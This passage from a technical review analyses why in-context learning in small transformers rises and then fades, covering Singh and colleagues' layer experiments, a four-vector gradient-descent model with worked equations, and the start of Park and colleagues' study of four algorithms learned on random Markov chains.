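This doesn't rule out every kind of luck, because the five remaining heads came from the same random initialisation and the experiment didn't change layer 2. But runs with other initial weights showed the same rise and fall, so a lucky start is an unconvincing explanation. In their 2024 experiments, Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy in layer 2. When they trained networks with only one of the eight layer-2 heads active, each head learned the task by itself, though more slowly than all eight together. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network. Initial weights seem to influence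 which heads perform ICL and when, but have much less influence on whether it emerges.

### Does ICL help CIWL in return?

Singh and colleagues' experiments show help in only one direction, from a partly formed CIWL to ICL, although the word "coopetition" suggests mutual benefit and they write of strategies "boosting each other". The best evidence about the other direction is the run in which they blocked previous-token attention. If ICL substantially boosted CIWL, CIWL should have formed noticeably later without ICL, but it did not.

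That result limits only the net effect of ICL on CIWL. ICL could help CIWL by training the shared layer 2 and hinder it by occupying heads in layer 1. Blocking ICL removes both influences, which might roughly cancel. Detecting help from ICL would require preserving its contribution to layer 2 while removing the conflict in layer 1. A first step would be to freeze layer 2 at the peak of ICL and then train layer 1 on CIWL-only data.

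Ku and colleagues raise the same question for IWL in general. They compare it to the Baldwin effect in evolutionary biology, in which organisms that can adapt during their lifetimes survive long enough for evolution to make the adaptation innate. ICL might likewise speed up the learning of stored associations by giving a network a working solution early on. They did not test this and leave it as a question for future research. There is no sign that CIWL needs this help in the small coopetition network, but the answer could be different on tasks where the stored solution is harder to find.

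Singh and colleagues did demonstrate help in the more surprising direction, from the strategy that dominates later to the one that dominates earlier. They call this "backwards hysteresis". Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on its past, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. Here it is "backwards" in that the network's early state seems to depend on its future state.

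The later strategy, CIWL, can help the earlier one, ICL, because "earlier" and "later" refer to when each strategy dominates the network's answers, not to when its circuit starts to form. CIWL's circuit starts to form early in training, long before it determines most of the answers, and it can help ICL during that time.

Backwards hysteresis matters for studying and designing training runs because removing the data that supports a competing strategy may not strengthen the remaining one. In these experiments, removing the fixed labels eliminated the strategy that eventually displaces ICL, but it also made ICL much harder to learn. Ordinary path dependence can operate at the same time, since the reusable layer 2 at the end of the standard run may be partly a result of the earlier ICL phase.

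### From transplanted weights to an ordinary run

The transplants establish that a finished layer 2 shaped by CIWL can speed up ICL. They do not establish whether this happens in ordinary training, where both layers learn together from the start and the gradients from ICL and CIWL act on the same weights.

The timing gives some reason for caution. In the CIWL-only run, layer 2 could support ICL only after about 9.8 million sequences, but in the standard run ICL was already strong after about 3 million. These times need not match, because the data differ and because a frozen layer must already be good enough to support ICL without further training. A layer that keeps learning can be useful much sooner, since ICL may need only a rough ability to match and copy to get off the plateau, and can then improve layer 2 itself. If so, CIWL helps ICL get started, and ICL may be responsible for much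 of the later development of the shared heads. The transplants don't show how much each strategy contributes.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues warned against freezing weights to isolate parts of a circuit, because the directions in which a layer writes its information depend on the initial weights. When they froze a trained layer 1 and let layer 2 learn, learning was far quicker if both came from the same initialisation. They therefore preferred to fix the activations, the values that the network computes for each input. The 2025 transplants fix weights, so their absolute learning speed may depend partly on how well the old and new halves happen to fit. The window is harder to explain this way, because all of its frozen weights came from a single run with one initialisation, and only the amount of CIWL training varied.

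The best evidence about ordinary runs comes from comparing training without transplants on two kinds of data. ICL forms quickly on standard data and slowly on ICL-only data, with every weight free to change in both cases. However, the random labels in the ICL-only data not only remove CIWL but also change the problem that ICL has to solve, because each class now appears with many labels instead of one. This greater variety might cause some of the delay. The transplants succeeded on the same ICL-only data, so the variety doesn't prevent fast learning once layer 2 is in place, but it could still slow the development of layer 2.

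The experiments make it likely that CIWL helps ICL form in ordinary training, but the size of the effect is unknown. The cleanest test would be to block CIWL while keeping the standard data. CIWL is harder to block than ICL, however, because disabling previous-token attention is enough to stop ICL, while layer 2 can learn CIWL without layer 1. A more practical experiment would give fixed labels to only some of the classes and reshuffle the rest. If CIWL helps ICL form, ICL on the reshuffled classes should form sooner as the share of fixed classes grows, at least until CIWL forms so quickly that ICL has no time to appear.

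## A four-vector model of strategies that help and then displace each other

Experiments on the two-layer transformer found that ICL and CIWL share layer 2, conflict in layer 1, and form at different speeds. They don't show whether these features are enough to make a strategy rise and fall, because even a small transformer has many others that might matter. To help answer this, Singh and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with four vectors and trained them by gradient descent on a loss that contains little more than the sharing, the conflict, the difference in speed, and a lasting preference for one strategy.

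The four-vector model builds on two earlier ones. A three-vector model explains why a circuit with several parts is slow to start, and a theory of competing pathways explains which circuit develops first, but neither explains why a circuit would fade after it has formed.

### Why a circuit with several parts forms suddenly

In 2024, Singh and colleagues used three vectors, $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, to represent the parts of a circuit. In an induction circuit these correspond to the previous-token head, matching and copying. The whole circuit is the tensor product $\mathbf a\otimes\mathbf b\otimes\mathbf c$, a table of all the products $a_i b_j c_k$, so one bad part spoils everything. The loss measures the squared distance from a target, marked with asterisks:

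$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k-a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for a single entry of $\mathbf a$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=-\sum_{j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k-a_i b_j c_k\right)b_j c_k$$

The last factor, $b_j c_k$, causes the plateau. While $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ are close to zero, changing $\mathbf a$ has almost no effect on the loss, and the same is true of each of the other vectors. When all three are exactly zero, every gradient is also zero, even though the loss is far from its minimum. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

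When a circuit has several parts, the error barely falls while they are all small. Suppose every part has reached 10 percent of its target. With one part, the squared error has already fallen by 19 percent, since $0.9^2=0.81$. With two parts, their product is at 1 percent of its target and the error has fallen by about 2 percent. With three parts, the error has fallen by only 0.2 percent. As the parts grow, each increases the gradient on the others, so the error drops suddenly after a long plateau.

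Starting with larger random vectors does not avoid the problem. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to its target, so most of its length is in the wrong direction and has to shrink before the small component along the target can dominate.

If $\mathbf c$ stays at its target throughout training, the model learns faster but the loss still drops suddenly. If both $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ stay at their targets, the plateau disappears and the error decays smoothly. Singh and colleagues used this to decide how many parts a real induction circuit has, by clamping operations in a transformer:

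- Fixing the attention pattern of one previous-token head made little difference, because the network still had to learn to copy what the head attended to.
- Fixing all of layer 1's contribution shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 iterations to about 75,000.
- Fixing the copying operation left a short plateau and a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations.
- Fixing any combination that left only copying or only layer-2 matching to learn made the improvement smooth, or nearly so.

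These results are good evidence for a three-part circuit, at least on the small task studied. But the three-vector model has only one solution to the task, and once gradient descent finds it, nothing in the loss pushes the vectors away from it.

### Which pathway develops first

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that can solve a task through several pathways. These networks are linear except for gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each input. The gates let the network compute functions that a linear network can't, but the equations are still simple enough to solve. The experimenters specify the gates in advance, whereas in some other accounts of transience the network learns a gate between circuits.

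In their main example, a network has to connect each of $M$ input domains to each of $M$ output domains, which makes $M^2$ routes. It could build a separate pathway for every route, or send $P$ routes through the same hidden layer. If training covers all the routes, learning follows

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\left(S-B_1^2B_2D\right)$$

$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left(S-B_1^2B_2D\right)$$

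$B_1$ is the strength of the input and output weights, $B_2$ is the strength of the hidden weights, and $\tau$ sets the timescale. $S$ and $D$ summarise the training data, and the bracketed term is the remaining error.

Sharing speeds up learning because shared weights receive a gradient from every route that uses them. With ten input and ten output domains, moving from separate pathways ($P=1$) to a fully shared one ($P=100$) multiplies the factor in front of the first equation by 10 and the factor in front of the second by 100. If one network contains both kinds of pathway, they contribute to the same output and so reduce the same error. The shared pathway removes most of that error before the separate ones have developed, which leaves them little to learn from. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race in which the pathways that share the most structure come to dominate.

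The theory predicts that if shared pathways dominate, a network should be able to handle combinations of input and output domains that it never encountered in training. In experiments with transformed images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this happened once training covered about 40 percent of the combinations, provided the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network learned the trained combinations just as well but did not generalise to new ones.

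The race helps explain why ICL, which applies one rule to every class, can develop before a strategy that has to store thousands of associations. It doesn't explain why the slower strategy would later replace ICL. Once one pathway has eliminated the error, the bracket is zero and all the pathways stop learning, so the faster strategy stays dominant. For a reversal, the slower strategy must still have some advantage, and something must remove the faster one rather than leave it in place.

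### The loss for two mechanisms

The 2025 model adds both. It has two mechanisms, and each is a tensor product of three vectors. Mechanism 1 stands for ICL and mechanism 2 for CIWL. Their separate losses are

$$M_1=\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k-a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

$$M_2=\sum_{l,j,k}\left(d^*_l b^*_j c^*_k-d_l b_j c_k\right)^2$$

Gradient descent minimises the combined loss

$$L=(M_1+\mu_1)\,M_2+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf a\otimes\mathbf d\rVert^2$$

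where the double bars with a square mean the sum of all squared entries. The ingredients correspond to features of the transformer as follows.

| Ingredient | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, in both mechanisms | Matching and copying in layer 2, which both strategies use |
| $\mathbf a$ | Layer 1 as ICL needs it, attending to the previous token |
| $\mathbf d$ | Layer 1 as CIWL needs it, attending to the label itself |
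| $\mu_1$ | The lasting advantage of CIWL over ICL |
| $\alpha$ | The strength of the conflict in layer 1 |
| The larger size of $\mathbf d$ | The slower development of CIWL |

The model multiplies the two mechanism losses because either strategy can solve the training task. If $\mu_1=0$, perfecting either mechanism makes the product zero. If $\mu_1$ is positive, a perfect mechanism 1 still leaves a loss of $\mu_1M_2$, which only mechanism 2 can remove. The last term increases the loss whenever $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ are both nonzero. If $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ are both positive, the loss reaches zero when $\mathbf b$, $\mathbf c$ and $\mathbf d$ match their targets and $\mathbf a$ is zero.

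The product also affects the order of events. Leaving aside the competition term, the gradient on a shared vector is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mathbf b}\left[(M_1+\mu_1)M_2\right]=M_2\frac{\partial M_1}{\partial\mathbf b}+(M_1+\mu_1)\frac{\partial M_2}{\partial\mathbf b}$$

Both mechanisms train $\mathbf b$, but the weight on each one's contribution depends on the other's remaining loss. The same weights apply to $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$. If $M_1$ falls from 1 to 0 while $\mu_1=0.1$, the weight on learning $\mathbf d$ falls from 1.1 to 0.1. Learning of mechanism 2 therefore becomes much slower once mechanism 1 has formed, but it does not stop. When mechanism 2 succeeds, $M_2$ approaches zero, and so does the gradient that kept $\mathbf a$ near its target. This leaves only the competition term, which pulls $\mathbf a$ towards zero.

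The model can thus behave like a race between mechanisms at first, then reverse the result. It also explains how a network can unlearn a working strategy while its training loss keeps falling, since the combined loss can improve even as Mechanism 1 gets worse.

### The simulated rise and fall

Singh and colleagues gave $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ 20 dimensions each and $\mathbf d$ 160, and set $\mu_1=\alpha=0.1$. They drew every entry's starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and used gradient descent with a step size of 1.

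Giving $\mathbf d$ more entries slows its learning because the simulations scale each sum of squares by the size of its tensor. If the scaling divides by the number of entries, each entry of $\mathbf d$ at first receives a gradient roughly eight times smaller than each entry of $\mathbf a$. Singh and colleagues chose the factor of eight rather than deriving it from the number of classes or any other property of the transformer.

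The simulation begins on a plateau. Mechanism 1 then forms quickly, and its loss is close to zero after about 5,000 steps. Later, $\mathbf d$ approaches its target, $\mathbf a$ shrinks, and the loss of mechanism 1 rises again. The transformer follows the same order, in which ICL forms first and CIWL then replaces it.

Around the time mechanism 1 was nearly complete in the simulation, mechanism 2 briefly got slightly worse before it resumed improving. Singh and colleagues had not planned this effect. When they looked again at the transformer, they saw that its loss on the CIWL test had briefly worsened in a similar way, which they had not noticed before.

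They do not fully understand the dip, but suggest that the competition pushes mechanism 2 back as mechanism 1 forms. The shared vectors could also explain it, because strengthening $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ for mechanism 1 while $\mathbf d$ is still mostly random would also amplify the wrong output of mechanism 2. Running the model with $\alpha=0$ would help to distinguish these explanations, since the competition term could not be the cause of a dip that remained without it.

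Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation with 12 random seeds. The timing and size of the changes varied, but the rise and fall of mechanism 1 and the dip in mechanism 2 mostly persisted. For some seeds, the vectors never left the initial plateau during the simulation. This is consistent with the model, because a saddle point can slow gradient descent for a very long time, but it means that the model does not always produce a transient mechanism, even with settings chosen to produce one. The transformer was more reliable, since changing its initial weights shifted the timing of ICL without preventing it.

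With $\mu_1=0$ and everything else unchanged, mechanism 1 formed first and stayed. The competition term then pushed $\mathbf d$ towards zero, so mechanism 2 got worse. Competition alone therefore ensures only that one mechanism suppresses the other, and transience in this model also depends on the lasting advantage $\mu_1$.

### The same model with single numbers

A smaller version makes it possible to follow the replacement by hand. It is an illustration and does not come from Singh and colleagues' paper. Each vector becomes a single number, every target is 1, and the shared parts are already complete, so $b=c=1$. The loss is then

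$$L=\left((1-a)^2+\mu_1\right)(1-d)^2+\alpha a^2d^2$$

and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=-2(1-a)(1-d)^2+2\alpha ad^2$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}=-2\left((1-a)^2+\mu_1\right)(1-d)+2\alpha a^2d$$

Gradient descent moves $a$ and $d$ opposite to these gradients. In each line, the first term pulls the number towards 1 and the second pulls it towards 0.

Suppose mechanism 1 has formed and mechanism 2 has not, so $a=1$ and $d=0$. The gradient is then zero for $a$ and $-2\mu_1$ for $d$. Any positive $\mu_1$ makes $d$ start to grow, but what happens next depends on how large $\mu_1$ is compared with $\alpha$.

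With $\mu_1=\alpha=0.1$, $d$ would level off at 0.5 if $a$ stayed at 1, but the competition term lowers $a$ as soon as $d$ is above zero. If $d$ were held at 0.5, $a$ would settle at about 0.91. With $a$ at 0.91, $d$ would settle at 0.57, and $a$ would then settle at 0.85. Repeating these steps gives the following values.

| $a$ held at | $d$ would settle at |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.91 | 0.57 |
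| 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.23 | 0.99 |

Training changes $a$ and $d$ at the same time, so these are not successive states of a run. They show that $a$ and $d have no intermediate equilibrium. Each fall in $a$ allows $d$ to rise further, and each rise in $d$ makes $a$ fall further, until $a=0$ and $d=1$. The combined loss falls from 0.1 to 0, while the loss of mechanism 1 on its own rises from 0 to 1.

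With $\mu_1=0$, nothing moves. The loss is already zero at $a=1$, $d=0$, and both gradients vanish.

With $\mu_1=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the value of $d$ starts to grow but levels off near 0.091, which lowers $a$ only to about 0.999. This small drop barely changes the value at which $d$ settles, so both stop changing. The loss is then about 0.0091. Mechanism 2 would bring it to zero, at $a=0$ and $d=1$, but gradient descent doesn't get there because the loss would have to rise along the way.

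The boundary between these outcomes follows from setting both gradients to zero. Writing $r$ for $d/(1-d)$, a balance point short of $a=0$, $d=1$ exists only if

$$\mu_1=\frac{\alpha r-\alpha^2r^4}{(1+\alpha r^2)^2}$$

for some positive $r$. When $\alpha=0.1$, the right-hand side is never larger than about 0.076. Above that value of $\mu_1$, mechanism 2 replaces mechanism 1 completely. Below it, mechanism 1 persists even though it is worse.

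This simplified version treats the shared parts as complete from the start, so it has no plateau and neither mechanism helps the other to form. It also has no vector sizes, so it lacks the difference in speed that they produce. If $a$ and $d$ both start at 0 with $\mu_1=0.1$, $d$ grows slightly faster than $a$ and mechanism 1 never leads. The example therefore had to begin with mechanism 1 already in place, which is one of the things the full model is meant to explain.

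Fixing $b$ and $c$ also removes a way to reduce the competition. In the full model, halving $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ while doubling $\mathbf b$ leaves both mechanisms unchanged but cuts the competition term to a sixteenth. If $b$ could change, it would slowly grow at the balance point found for $\mu_1=0.01$, so that point would no longer be one of balance. The value 0.076 is therefore specific to this small version and is a poor guide to where the boundary lies with four vectors. The example does establish that a strategy with a lasting advantage can fail to displace one that was learned first.

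### Making in-context learning last

The runs with $\mu_1=0$ suggested an experiment on the transformer. If ICL fades because CIWL is ultimately better at the training task, ICL should persist on data that removes that advantage. Singh and colleagues looked for a change in the data that would make ICL better without making CIWL impossible.

They found one in how the two strategies match. CIWL compares the query drawing with a label, which is always the same for a given class. ICL compares it with another drawing of the same class, which can be any of 20 and usually looks somewhat different. That variation could make matching less precise under ICL, so in the new training data they made the relevant context drawing identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings and one label across the training set, so CIWL had to store the same associations as before.

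In the two-layer network, this was enough to make ICL persist. The Flip score rose towards 1, the value for a network that always follows the context, and stayed there. With ordinary bursty data, it had risen and then fallen to 0.

Singh and colleagues then tried the same change in a 12-layer transformer with feedforward blocks, using the setup from their 2023 work. Each context contains eight labeled drawings, and they made the three from the query's class identical to the query. Again the Flip score showed no sign of declining. This result is weaker because the larger network loses ICL much more slowly, and even the ordinary run had not lost it completely by the end of the experiment. Singh and colleagues had shown in 2023 that ICL can look persistent when training stops too early. The comparison between the two runs is still some evidence, but only longer training could show that ICL lasts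 in the larger network.

The experiment is the best evidence that the four-vector model is useful. The experimenters used the model to identify a quantity that should matter and found a property of the data that plausibly controls it, and the transformer behaved as predicted. Few toy models of neural networks lead to a successful intervention on a network with many more parts.

However, the result does not show that the intervention worked by reducing $\mu_1$. Finding an identical drawing is probably also easier to learn than recognising a different drawing of the same character, so ICL may have formed sooner. Other studies show that changing the context can affect how quickly both strategies are learned, although they increased the number of related examples rather than making one example identical to the query. *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites 2025 findings by Zucchet and colleagues and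 by Bratulić and colleagues that repetition in the context accelerates ICL. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found that bursty sequences slowed IWL early in training, although performance on its IWL test eventually reached the same level with or without repetition.

In the four-vector model with its standard settings, greater speed alone would probably not stop mechanism 1 from fading, because it is already the faster of the two mechanisms and still fades. A transformer might behave differently, because an earlier and stronger ICL circuit leaves less error for CIWL to learn from and could delay CIWL for longer than anyone has trained the network.

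Singh and colleagues also describe ICL as "asymptotically preferred" in these runs, which is a stronger claim than saying that it persists. When $\mu_1=0$, neither mechanism is preferred, because each can bring the loss to zero. Mechanism 1 prevails because it forms first. This is kinetic competition, where the order of formation decides the outcome even if the later circuit would be equally good or better. In the single-number example, mechanism 1 persisted even with $\mu_1=0.01$, when it was slightly worse. So ICL might persist on matched drawings because it is better than CIWL, because it is just as good and formed first, or because it is slightly worse but hard to displace.

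Two experiments could separate these possibilities. One is to train a network on matched drawings with previous-token attention blocked, so that only CIWL can form, and compare its final loss with that of the network that kept ICL. The other is to take a network that already relies on CIWL and train it further on matched drawings. If ICL replaced CIWL, training on matched drawings would lead to ICL regardless of which strategy formed first, whereas if CIWL stayed, the order of formation would matter.

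The ICL that persists may also be less general than the ICL that fades on ordinary data. A network trained on matched drawings can solve every sequence by finding an exact copy of the query, without learning that two different drawings show the same character. Anyone hoping to use this method to preserve a flexible ability would need to test the network on contexts that contain no exact copy.

### What the model assumes and what it predicts

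Much of the model's behaviour follows from how Singh and colleagues built it. They chose a positive $\mu_1$ so that mechanism 2 would be better in the end, a positive $\alpha$ so that the two mechanisms would conflict, and a larger $\mathbf d$ so that mechanism 2 would be slower. Given these choices, it is not very surprising that mechanism 1 appears early and later disappears. The simulation does confirm that the choices work together, which wasn't guaranteed, because a larger conflict or a smaller advantage might have left mechanism 1 in place permanently, as in the single-number example.

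The layer swaps and ablations provide good evidence that the two strategies share parts in layer 2 and conflict in layer 1, but the form of the conflict is less certain. In the transformer, eight layer-1 heads can divide the work between the two strategies, whereas the four-vector model has a single penalty on the sizes of $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$. Rescaling the shared vectors can make that penalty arbitrarily small, so the loss doesn't strictly rule out two complete mechanisms side by side. Mechanism 1 fades in the simulations partly because of the path gradient descent takes.

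Multiplying the mechanism losses is a convenient way to express that either strategy is sufficient. In a real network, both strategies contribute to the same probabilities, and the training loss is calculated from those probabilities rather than separately for each strategy. This is closer to the pathways of Saxe and colleagues, which add their outputs and learn from a common error. In both models, progress by one strategy weakens the gradient on the other, but the size and duration of this effect may differ.

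The least supported part of the model is $\mu_1$, which reflects the fact that CIWL eventually dominates but doesn't explain it. The difficulty of matching different drawings is a reasonable explanation, and the matched-drawing experiment supports it. Identical drawings might also make the correct position stand out more, reducing the stray softmax attention that Singh and colleagues blamed in 2023. But nobody has measured $\mu_1$ separately from the rise and fall it is supposed to explain. Comparing the final losses of a network restricted to ICL and one restricted to CIWL on the same ordinary data would provide an estimate.

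The model also explains help less well than displacement. The two mechanisms share $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, but they may not train them in the same direction. At the start, the direction in which mechanism 1 pulls $\mathbf b$ depends on whether $\mathbf a$ points partly towards or partly away from its target, and mechanism 2's pull on $\mathbf b$ depends on $\mathbf d$ in the same way. For random vectors, these pulls agree only about half the time. The pull from $\mathbf d$ also tends to be weaker, because a random vector's typical alignment with its target falls from about 0.22 in 20 dimensions to 0.08 in 160.

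The four-vector model doesn't clearly reproduce the finding that ICL forms much faster when CIWL is available. All the simulations that Singh and colleagues report include both mechanisms, and measuring how much CIWL helps would require a comparison with mechanism 1 alone. For now, the evidence that CIWL helps ICL comes from the transformer experiments. Singh and colleagues give three conditions for transient ICL (useful, on the way to CIWL, and fast). The model includes usefulness and speed by design, but represents being on the way to CIWL only through the shared vectors.

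The dip in mechanism 2 is a more genuine prediction, because Singh and colleagues did not choose any part of the model to produce it and only afterwards found a matching dip in the transformer. This match makes it less likely that the curves resemble each other by coincidence. But a brief dip is a modest feature to reproduce, and it has at least two possible explanations. Their case would be stronger if varying the number of classes changed the dip's size or timing in the same way in the model and the transformer.

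A matching curve can show that a model's ingredients are enough to produce a pattern, but not that the network produces it in the same way. The four-vector model has adjustable sizes, a preference and a competition strength, and Singh and colleagues compared the shapes of the curves but did not fit them quantitatively. Quite different assumptions can also produce the same rise and fall. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derives it without a competing mechanism and argues that transformers follow the same pattern.

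Interventions can separate such explanations better than curves. The layer swaps already favour two strategies with a shared layer in the small Omniglot network. To test the model further, Singh and colleagues could train networks on mixtures that vary the fraction of sequences with matched drawings. If the matched sequences gradually reduce CIWL's advantage, and if the single-number example is a fair guide, ICL should fade almost completely below some fraction and persist almost completely above it. If the final balance between the two strategies instead changed steadily with the fraction, that would suggest that the conflict in layer 1 is milder than the model assumes.

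## Four competing algorithms in transformers trained on Markov chains

In the Omniglot experiments, researchers distinguish strategies by the network's answers on a few specially built tests. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) chose a task where they could write each strategy as a formula and calculate its prediction for any input. They trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains and identified four strategies, which they call algorithms. One appears early and works well on new chains, but another later replaces it, much as CIWL replaces ICL.

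### The chains and the training task

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The entry $T(i,j)$ of its transition matrix $T$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, so each row adds up to one. Over a long run, a typical chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares form its stationary distribution, $\pi$.

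Before training, Park and colleagues drew $K$ random ten-state transition matrices and kept them fixed, with $K$ ranging from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two. They drew each row from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of ten probabilities equally likely. For each training sequence, they picked one of the $K$ chains at random and generated 512 states from it. A two-layer transformer with feedforward blocks and a 64-dimensional residual stream was trained to predict each state from the ones before it. The standard run lasted about 108,000 steps of 128 sequences. The network could memorise the chains because the same $K$ chains were used throughout training, even though individual sequences almost never repeated.

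In-distribution tests use new sequences from one of the training chains, and out-of-distribution tests use sequences from a newly drawn chain. Park and colleagues usually gave the network 400 states of context. They built a predicted transition matrix $\hat T$ from its predictions for sequences ending in each of the ten states, and compared it with the true matrix $T^*$.

Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They averaged it over the rows, giving each row the weight of its state in the true stationary distribution:

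$$D=\sum_i \pi^*(i)\sum_j \hat T(i,j)\log\frac{\hat T(i,j)}{T^*(i,j)}$$

If a two-state chain stays in state B with probability 0.6 and the network predicts 0.9, that row contributes $0.9\log(0.9/0.6)+0.1\log(0.1/0.4)\approx 0.23$ before weighting.

### Formulas for the four algorithms

Each of the four algorithms uses either unigram or bigram statistics of the context and predicts by either inference or retrieval. Unigram statistics record how often each state occurs, and bigram statistics record how often each state follows another. Inference computes the prediction directly from these statistics. Retrieval uses them to identify which of the $K$ stored chains produced the context, then predicts from that chain.

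Suppose the context is $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and there are $m$ possible states. State $j$ occurs $N_j$ times, it directly follows state $i$ on $N_{ij}$ occasions, and $N_{i\cdot}$ is the number of times that anything follows $i$. Unigram inference gives the next state $j$ the probability

$$\frac{N_j}{t}$$

and bigram inference, with $i$ as the current state, gives it

$$\frac{1+N_{ij}}{m+N_{i\cdot}}$$

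The added 1 keeps the probability of an unseen transition above zero. An induction head can do most of this calculation by spreading its attention over all the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes such soft matching as a smoothed estimate over partial matches, not just copying.

Retrieval needs a likelihood for each stored chain, which is the probability of the context if that chain had produced it. The unigram version ignores the order of the states, and the bigram version multiplies the probabilities of the observed transitions:

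$$L_n^{\text{uni}}=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\pi_n(x_s)\qquad\qquad L_n^{\text{bi}}=\prod_{s=2}^{t}T_n(x_{s-1},x_s)$$

The prediction is then an average over the stored chains, in which $p_n$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $n$:

$$\frac{\sum_n p_n\,L_n\,T_n(x_t,j)}{\sum_n p_n\,L_n}$$

Even unigram retrieval therefore predicts from the current state. It ignores order only when it weighs the chains against each other.

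Park and colleagues compare retrieval to the "in-weights" solution in the 2023 work on transience. It is closer to CIWL, which also uses the context to choose among stored associations. All four algorithms count as ICL in the broad sense, so "transient ICL" in this task more precisely means that bigram inference is transient.

### One context, four predictions

Suppose the network has stored two equally common Markov chains, each with states A and B. One stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.2. Given the context AAAABBBB, the network has to predict how likely the next state is to be B.

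1. Unigram inference counts four Bs among eight states and predicts 0.5.
2. Unigram retrieval can't tell the stored chains apart, because each spends half its time in each state. It gives them equal weight and predicts $(0.9+0.2)/2=0.55$.
3. Bigram inference finds that B was followed by B three times and by A never, so it predicts $(1+3)/(2+3)=0.8$.
4. Bigram retrieval notes that the context stays put six times and switches once. The likelihoods are $0.9^6\times0.1\approx0.053$ and $0.2^6\times0.8\approx0.00005$, which favour the first chain by about 1,000 to 1. The prediction is just under 0.9.

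If the 0.9 chain did produce this context, bigram retrieval gives the right answer after eight states, while the estimate from bigram inference is still fairly inaccurate. For chains with ten possible states, the gap closes slowly. A context of length 400 contains each state about 40 times, and an estimate of a 0.1 probability from 40 transitions has a typical error of nearly 0.05. Retrieval avoids this error once it has identified the chain, because the weights store the exact row of transition probabilities. Retrieval therefore keeps an advantage on the training data, which lowers the training loss most at the early positions of each sequence, where inference has few transitions to count.

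The example is extreme in that random ten-state chains usually have different stationary distributions. Unigram retrieval therefore does narrow the choice of chain, though less than bigram retrieval does.

### Why retrieval fails on a new chain

Suppose the context comes from a chain that was not in the training set and stays in the same state with probability 0.6. Bigram inference approaches 0.6 as the context gets longer. Bigram retrieval can't, because it only has the 0.9 and 0.2 chains to choose from.

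Each transition that stays in the same state multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 chain by $0.9/0.2=4.5$, and each switch divides them by $0.8/0.1=8$. The odds therefore favour the 0.9 chain whenever more than about 58 percent of transitions stay in the same state. In a very long context, close to 60 percent do, so bigram retrieval assigns the 0.9 chain a probability close to 1 and predicts 0.9.

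| Algorithm | Chance of another B after AAAABBBB | The same after a very long context from the 0.6 chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Bigram inference | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bigram retrieval | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |

More context makes retrieval less accurate here. With no context, retrieval would average the stored chains and predict 0.55, which has a KL divergence of about 0.005 from the truth. With a very long context, it would put nearly all its weight on the nearest stored chain, and the divergence would be about 0.23.

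Storing hundreds of chains removes the problem for two-state chains. Two numbers describe such a chain completely, so one of the stored chains should be close to the new one. But a ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, and in that many dimensions even the nearest of many random points is far away. Park and colleagues checked this by measuring how far a new chain is from the nearest chain in a stored set and from the average of all possible chains. As the number of states grew, the distance to the nearest chain grew much faster than the distance to the average, and the size of the stored set made only a small difference.

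### Mapping the phases

To find out which algorithm a network uses, Park and colleagues ran two tests on every checkpoint for every value of $K$.

One test shuffles the context, which keeps the number of As and Bs the same but changes their order, so it changes only the bigram algorithms' predictions. If AAAABBBB becomes ABBAABAB, the unigram predictions stay at 0.5 and 0.55, but bigram inference drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and bigram retrieval from about 0.9 to about 0.2. The score is the rise in KL divergence after shuffling, divided by the divergence of a predictor that always gives the true stationary distribution. Park and colleagues limit it to between 0 and 1.

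The other test detects retrieval. They give the network a sequence from a new chain and compare its predicted matrix with two sets of $K$ matrices, the ones from training and a fresh set that the network has never encountered. The score is

$$1-\frac{\min_{T\in\text{training set}} \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\hat T)}{\min_{T\in\text{fresh set}} \mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\hat T)}$$

again limited to the range from 0 to 1. A network that relies only on the context has no reason to land nearer to one set than the other, so the fraction is about 1 and the score about 0. A network that outputs a stored chain exactly gets a score of 1.

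Together the two scores divide the plane of training time and data diversity into four regions, or phases, one for each algorithm. Park and colleagues then compared the network's predictions directly with those of the formulas, and each formula matched the network well in its own region.

| $K$ | Order of the leading algorithms during training |
|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
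| 64 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

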